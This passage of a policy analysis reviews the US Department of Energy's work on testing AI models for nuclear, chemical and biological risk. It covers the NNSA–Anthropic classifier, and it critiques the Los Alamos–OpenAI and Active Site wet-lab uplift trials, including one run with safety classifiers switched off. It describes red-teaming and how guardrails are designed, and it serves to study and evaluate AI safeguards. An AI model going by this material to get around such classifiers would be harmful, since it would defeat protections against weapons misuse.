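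Anthropic has described how it and NNSA built the classifier. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, then used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic test prompts. NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels matched the expected ones, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

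In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Because all the errors were misses, the overall error rate (3.8%) must equal the miss rate (5.2%) multiplied by the share of prompts that were about weapons, so that share was about 73%.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300, which would leave roughly 80 harmless ones. Zero false alarms in 80 prompts is a good result, but at the 95% confidence level the true rate could still be nearly 4%. The overwhelming majority of real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, so even a 1% false-alarm rate could produce far more false alarms than real cases.

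The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of real Claude traffic. When the Middle East was in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but such prompts are easier to catch than those from people trying to hide their intentions.

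The classifier monitors what users ask about, not whether Claude knows how to build a bomb, so it is closer to the "model guardrails" in section 4.1(b) than to the evaluation tools. It is also the only publicly described guardrail to come out of DOE's work with AI companies in this period.

Outsiders can check very little of this because the indicators, test prompts and red-team findings are all private. Even the partners could not fully check each other's work, since NNSA could not show Anthropic classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Synthetic prompts avoided both problems, but they meant that NNSA validated the classifier on invented conversations. The only account of how it performs on real ones comes from Anthropic.

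Some secrecy is unavoidable, because an attacker who read a published list of indicators would know what to avoid saying. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body with which Anthropic planned to share its approach, also releases material from its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* only after experts have reviewed it. But NNSA could publish how many questions it asked, who marked the answers and how it defined a failure, without helping anyone build a weapon.

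A political dispute then put the partnership in doubt. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and on 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Fortune (2026) reported that some agencies had six months to phase it out. The order affected DOE directly because Claude was available at the Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

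An NNSA spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor (*Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor*, Vol. 30 No. 9) that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Trump may not have meant "use" to include testing a model for dangerous knowledge, but NNSA can't test Claude without access to it. There is no public record of what DOE decided about the tests in the review.

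### Infrastructure, chemistry and biology

Outside nuclear weapons, DOE's most concrete tool is for the electricity system. By mid-2026, its cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore had built the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which runs adversarial tests on models that users upload. SC Media's *DOE, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory partner on AI testbed* lists utilities, grid operators and vendors among the intended users. The testbed only partly fits the order's terms "critical infrastructure" and "energy security", because it tests for weaknesses in a model that a utility might install, while section 4.1(b) was about whether a model's outputs could be a threat.

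For chemistry and biology, the public record consists mostly of reports by bodies other than the Energy Department. In its 180-day update, the White House (2024) said that Homeland Security had recommended ways to reduce the misuse of AI for chemical and biological threats. Homeland Security published its report that June, warning that AI could change how accessible CBRN attacks are and how likely they are to succeed, and that weaknesses in existing biological and chemical security rules would add to the danger.

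The contributions of DOE's experts to this report are not public. The White House also said that DOE worked with Homeland Security and the White House science office on a separate study of how people could misuse AI to engineer dangerous biological materials. That study does not appear to be public either.

The National Academies' study came out in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. It found that existing AI tools could help design relatively simple things such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch, and that making a biological agent still took physical laboratory work. Both findings date from early 2025, and the tools have advanced since. The order gave DOE no part in the study, but the finding about laboratory work is directly relevant to what Los Alamos was doing with OpenAI.

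### From testing models to using them

DOE's turn from testing AI to using it for science began under Biden, not Trump. In FASST, its 2024 proposal to Congress, DOE mostly asked for data, computers and scientific models, with safety as one of several benefits.

Trump kept the scientific work in Biden's order but dropped most of the safety work. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 and directed DOE to build a platform combining the laboratories' supercomputers, federal datasets, scientific models and AI agents that can run experiments. The department had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific challenge. Biden had allowed the same period for the testing plan. Like Biden's order, Trump's provides no money itself and depends on available appropriations.

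The Genesis order requires DOE to protect classified data, secure its supply chain, make outside partners comply with export controls, and vet everyone who wants access. These duties protect the platform from espionage and theft. None of them requires DOE to test whether a model on the platform could help someone make a weapon, even though biotechnology is one of the mission's priority fields. The yearly report to the president must cover computing, users, research results and partnerships, but not hazards.

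NNSA's role has changed too. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quoted its administrator, Brandon Williams, joking that his job in the mission is "to run the dark side of that". The agency had just authorized its first cloud system for secret and restricted nuclear data. The system could be very useful for classified tests of AI models, but NNSA presented it as support for Genesis.

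Williams wrote in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published in War on the Rocks, that the platform would help improve warhead designs. Section 4.1(b) had restricted DOE's evaluation work to guarding against threats, and the Genesis order has no such restriction.

At the end of January 2025, ten days after Trump revoked Biden's order, OpenAI said it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and give about 15,000 scientists at DOE's laboratories access to its models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, OpenAI researchers with security clearances would selectively review nuclear uses and advise on AI safety. The company would be checking how the laboratories used its model, whereas the government was supposed to check the model itself under Biden's order.

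A memorandum between OpenAI and DOE followed on 18 December 2025. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the memorandum as covering information sharing and allowing for later agreements on particular projects. OpenAI mentioned its biological evaluations with Los Alamos as existing work and announced no new evaluations.

OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) contains firmer promises. They include $4 million of access to its coding tool Codex for about 2,000 researchers, or $2,000 each, and $3 million of support for two research campaigns. Selected biologists at the laboratories would get GPT-Rosalind, a bioscience model. Some laboratory leaders would also get early access to new models to prepare "workflows, evaluations, and infrastructure". Early access would make it easier to test a model for biological risks before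 its release, but OpenAI did not promise such tests.

In November 2026, the Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* still described the department as "leading the way" in adversarial testing of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The page attributed this work to a national strategy in executive orders and national security memoranda, although Trump had by then withdrawn both documents that publicly told the department to do it.

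## How far the Los Alamos–OpenAI study answered the order

DOE's headquarters has not published any biological tests of AI models under the order, so the Los Alamos study with OpenAI is the obvious candidate for meeting the biological part of section 4.1(b). The partners announced it on 10 July 2024, sixteen days before the department's plan was due. Los Alamos scientists published the results seventeen months later, after changing the model and dropping experts, voice and video from the original design.

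### What the partners announced

Los Alamos and OpenAI planned to test GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, which handled speech and images as well as text. Someone at a laboratory bench could show it the equipment through a camera and ask aloud what to do next. OpenAI also planned to test an unreleased real-time voice system. Its earlier experiments had found that GPT-4 gave "mild uplift" to people looking for information that could help create a biological threat, but those participants only wrote answers, and describing a laboratory technique is much easier than performing it on real samples.

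Participants would do harmless tasks that stood in for more dangerous ones. In the first, they would get genetically engineered *E. coli* to produce insulin, according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*. The accounts differ on who would take part. OpenAI promised both experts and novices, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) mentioned only experts, and Axios described a participant who might have no molecular biology skills. The difference matters because the order's definition of a dangerous model gives help for non-experts as its first example, and helping trained biologists work faster is a different kind of risk.

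Los Alamos wrote that the evaluations "will support" the order. OpenAI more carefully called the laboratories' role under the order "important to OpenAI". It also tied the study to its Preparedness Framework (its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities) and to commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul, so it had reasons to do the study even without Biden's order. A new AI risk group called AIRTAG would lead the work at Los Alamos.

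### What ten employees did

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience. They randomly assigned five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model that they used through text, and the other five to use only the internet. Each participant had about three days to put a supplied piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin.

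The team had started with the multimodal version it had promised, but volunteers found the voice annoying, the questions too frequent and the camera hard to set up, and most ended up relying on the text. The model's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that o1 seemed to fix these problems, although its long answers slowed people down. They give no success rates for the multimodal version, so there are still no figures on whether voice and vision help people at the bench, which was the question in the original announcement.

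Participants with AI could also use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which searches the web in several steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes it as running on an early version of o3, a newer model, so the AI group probably had help from more than o1. OpenAI launched the mode in February 2025, so unless Los Alamos had early access, the final version of the experiment took place after Trump had revoked the order.

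| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These figures follow the paper's table of individual participants. In the text, Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one more person in the internet group succeeded at the second attempt, but the table shows two more, and their total of three is correct only if there were two.

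The first row shows a difference of only two people, though it looks impressive. Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. The two-sided probability is about 0.52 for one success in five against three in five, and 1 for each of the other two rows.

A study this small was unlikely to produce a clear result. With five people in each group, the number who succeed must differ by at least four to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. If AI raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a study of this size would detect the effect only about one time in seven. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 20 people per group by the standard approximation, and somewhat more with the exact test.

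When volunteers in either group got stuck, an expert offered help, and anyone who could not continue got brief guidance before a second attempt. This kept people moving through the experiment, which helped show where they went wrong. But a participant who has had a hint from a biologist is no longer relying on the internet alone, and the paper doesn't report how much help each person had.

### The laboratory's claim of uplift

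Los Alamos National Laboratory described the work in a newsletter item, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), five months before the paper came out. According to the item, the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors" in complex biological experiments, for good or ill.

Romero-Severson and colleagues are much more cautious. They call the study a pilot that was "not sufficiently powered to yield statistically significant results" and describe the results as consistent with uplift. That is fair, but results from ten people can be consistent with both uplift and no uplift.

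The newsletter leaves out the number of participants and the comparison group, so most readers would conclude that Los Alamos had measured an effect. It could be defended as a claim about *how* AI might help, since the team did watch people use it. It also describes the participants learning to "produce and purify insulin", but in the paper they made proinsulin and collected the bacteria for analysis, without purifying anything.

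### Section 4.1(b), term by term

| Requirement | What the study provided | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for six threat areas | Work on biology, through a harmless stand-in | One area, in part |
| Evaluation tools | A pilot experiment and advice on designing others | Poor |
| Testbeds | A biology laboratory with ordinary equipment | Poor |
| Ability to assess near-future models | A task that most people finished without AI | Poor |
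| Guardrails | Suggestions | Poor |
| Consultation with AI companies | Models and technical advice from OpenAI | Good |
| Solely protective purpose | Research on both misuse and beneficial use | Partial |
| 270-day deadline | An announcement before it, results almost 17 months after it | Poor |

An evaluation tool is only useful if DOE can reuse it on the next model. Another team could repeat the proinsulin experiment, but it would need new participants, an ethics review and weeks or months of work. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that nobody could do this for every new release. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) also defines a testbed as equipped for "replicable" testing, which is difficult if staff step in whenever a volunteer gets stuck.

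The task was also too easy for assessing future models. Three of the five people without AI finished it within two attempts. Even if all five people with AI had finished, Fisher's test would have given a p-value of 0.44, so this measure could not have detected the benefit of even a perfect assistant. The authors acknowledge that the task had "low resolving power", which they say may be partly due to the help from staff.

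As a guardrail, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common biological equipment, because novices often made mistakes with it. They did not build or test such a filter. It would also refuse students and technicians, who ask these questions constantly, and a determined attacker can look for the manual online.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions the Los Alamos work alongside the safeguards the company was putting in place. OpenAI doesn't attribute any of them to the laboratory's findings, and it was not waiting for further wet-lab studies before acting.

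The word "solely" in section 4.1(b) causes a smaller problem. The paragraph permits only one purpose, and a lawyer would have trouble fitting the study into it because both partners also wanted to find out how AI could help scientists. The experiment wasn't sinister, and it is hard to study misuse of an AI laboratory assistant without learning how to make a better one.

The funding suggests that the laboratory chose the project itself. The money came from Laboratory Directed Research and Development, the discretionary fund that Los Alamos spends on its own research ideas, and from a fellowship for the lead author. OpenAI supplied access to the models. This does not rule out a role for the Secretary of Energy, because a department can count existing work towards its plan. However, Romero-Severson and colleagues never mention the order. They also write that uplift studies might become part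 of a broader capacity for assessing AI risk, which would be odd if they thought they were already carrying out the department's programme.

OpenAI, too, has stopped connecting the study to the order. When it looked back on the collaboration in July 2026, it described evaluations of how scientists can safely use "multimodal AI systems" and did not mention the order. The published results, however, come from the version without voice or video.

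### Why the study still has some value

A defender of the study could reply that this reading of section 4.1(b) is too literal. Biden's underlying worry was that AI would help people make weapons, and a written test of a model can be a poor guide to that. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Experts scored an average of 22% on portions of it, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models on their own scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A DOE tool that scored only outputs would miss this large gap between what models can produce alone and what novices get out of them, so Los Alamos was right to put people in a laboratory.

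The paper also gives useful advice on method. It recommends that a task be safe, hard enough that few people can finish it without AI, and representative of what an attacker might need to do. The task should also have objective measures of success and be split into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Too many people could finish the study's own task without AI, but a pilot is a reasonable way to find that out.

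The researchers' most relevant proposal for DOE is to run large human studies, identify exactly where AI helps, and use those moments to build a benchmark of text, audio and video for testing every new model. Such a benchmark would be close to the reusable tool in section 4.1(b), but Los Alamos has not published one.

The study therefore counts as research on the order's subject, but not as DOE's answer to the order. It left the department without a working biological test, and there is no available evidence that anyone at headquarters asked for it.

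### A larger trial outside the department

Before the Los Alamos paper appeared, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already run the kind of large study that Los Alamos recommended. In the summer of 2025 it put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and cites the Los Alamos study as one of the few earlier attempts to measure hands-on work.

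The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the skills needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The team randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Staff gave participants no scientific instruction. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the team had registered its main measure in advance.

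On that measure, completion of the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI seriously hindering people or more than doubling their success rate. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but a doubling would hardly reassure a security official.

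AI looked more helpful on some of the smaller measures. In cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but was significant when the team counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which again includes the possibility of no benefit.

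The models did badly at molecular cloning, which involves joining pieces of DNA, and often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Co-author Joe Torres told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

The AI companies' Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded Hong and colleagues' study. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with its design and operations. A finding of no significant uplift is convenient for these companies, so it matters that the team registered its analysis before it knew who had used AI, and that the funders had no authority over the design. But two of the funders had representatives on the advisory board that authorised publication.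 Hong and colleagues do not list DOE among the funders or thank any of its laboratories.

The trial finished before the Los Alamos paper came out, but it matched much of the paper's advice. It was large, several companies contributed, and it measured success with instruments. It also used a task that few people can finish without AI, as the paper recommended. This exposed a weakness in the advice, because it is hard to detect a difference between two groups when almost everyone in both fails. The designers had expected success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rate without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

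The two teams disagree about statistics. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much for formal hypothesis tests to make sense, and that researchers should describe in detail what participants do. They suggest that if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the AI group should have at least 100 people. This rule of thumb is weak because it uses the chance of giving up rather than the chance of succeeding with AI, and a group of 100 would miss a one-in-a-hundred success more than a third of the time. Variation between people is also a good reason to randomise a large group, as Active Site did. Still, Active Site's trial supports the case for detailed description, because its step-by-step records were more informative than its main result.

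Active Site kept the participants' chat logs, so researchers could study the mechanisms that Los Alamos had wanted them to look for. SecureBio and the think tank RAND have since analysed them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. This affects forecasts of the risk, because companies can correct a model's mistakes much faster than a novice can learn to handle cells. Active Site wants to repeat the trial as models improve. The newest model in the first trial dates from August 2025.
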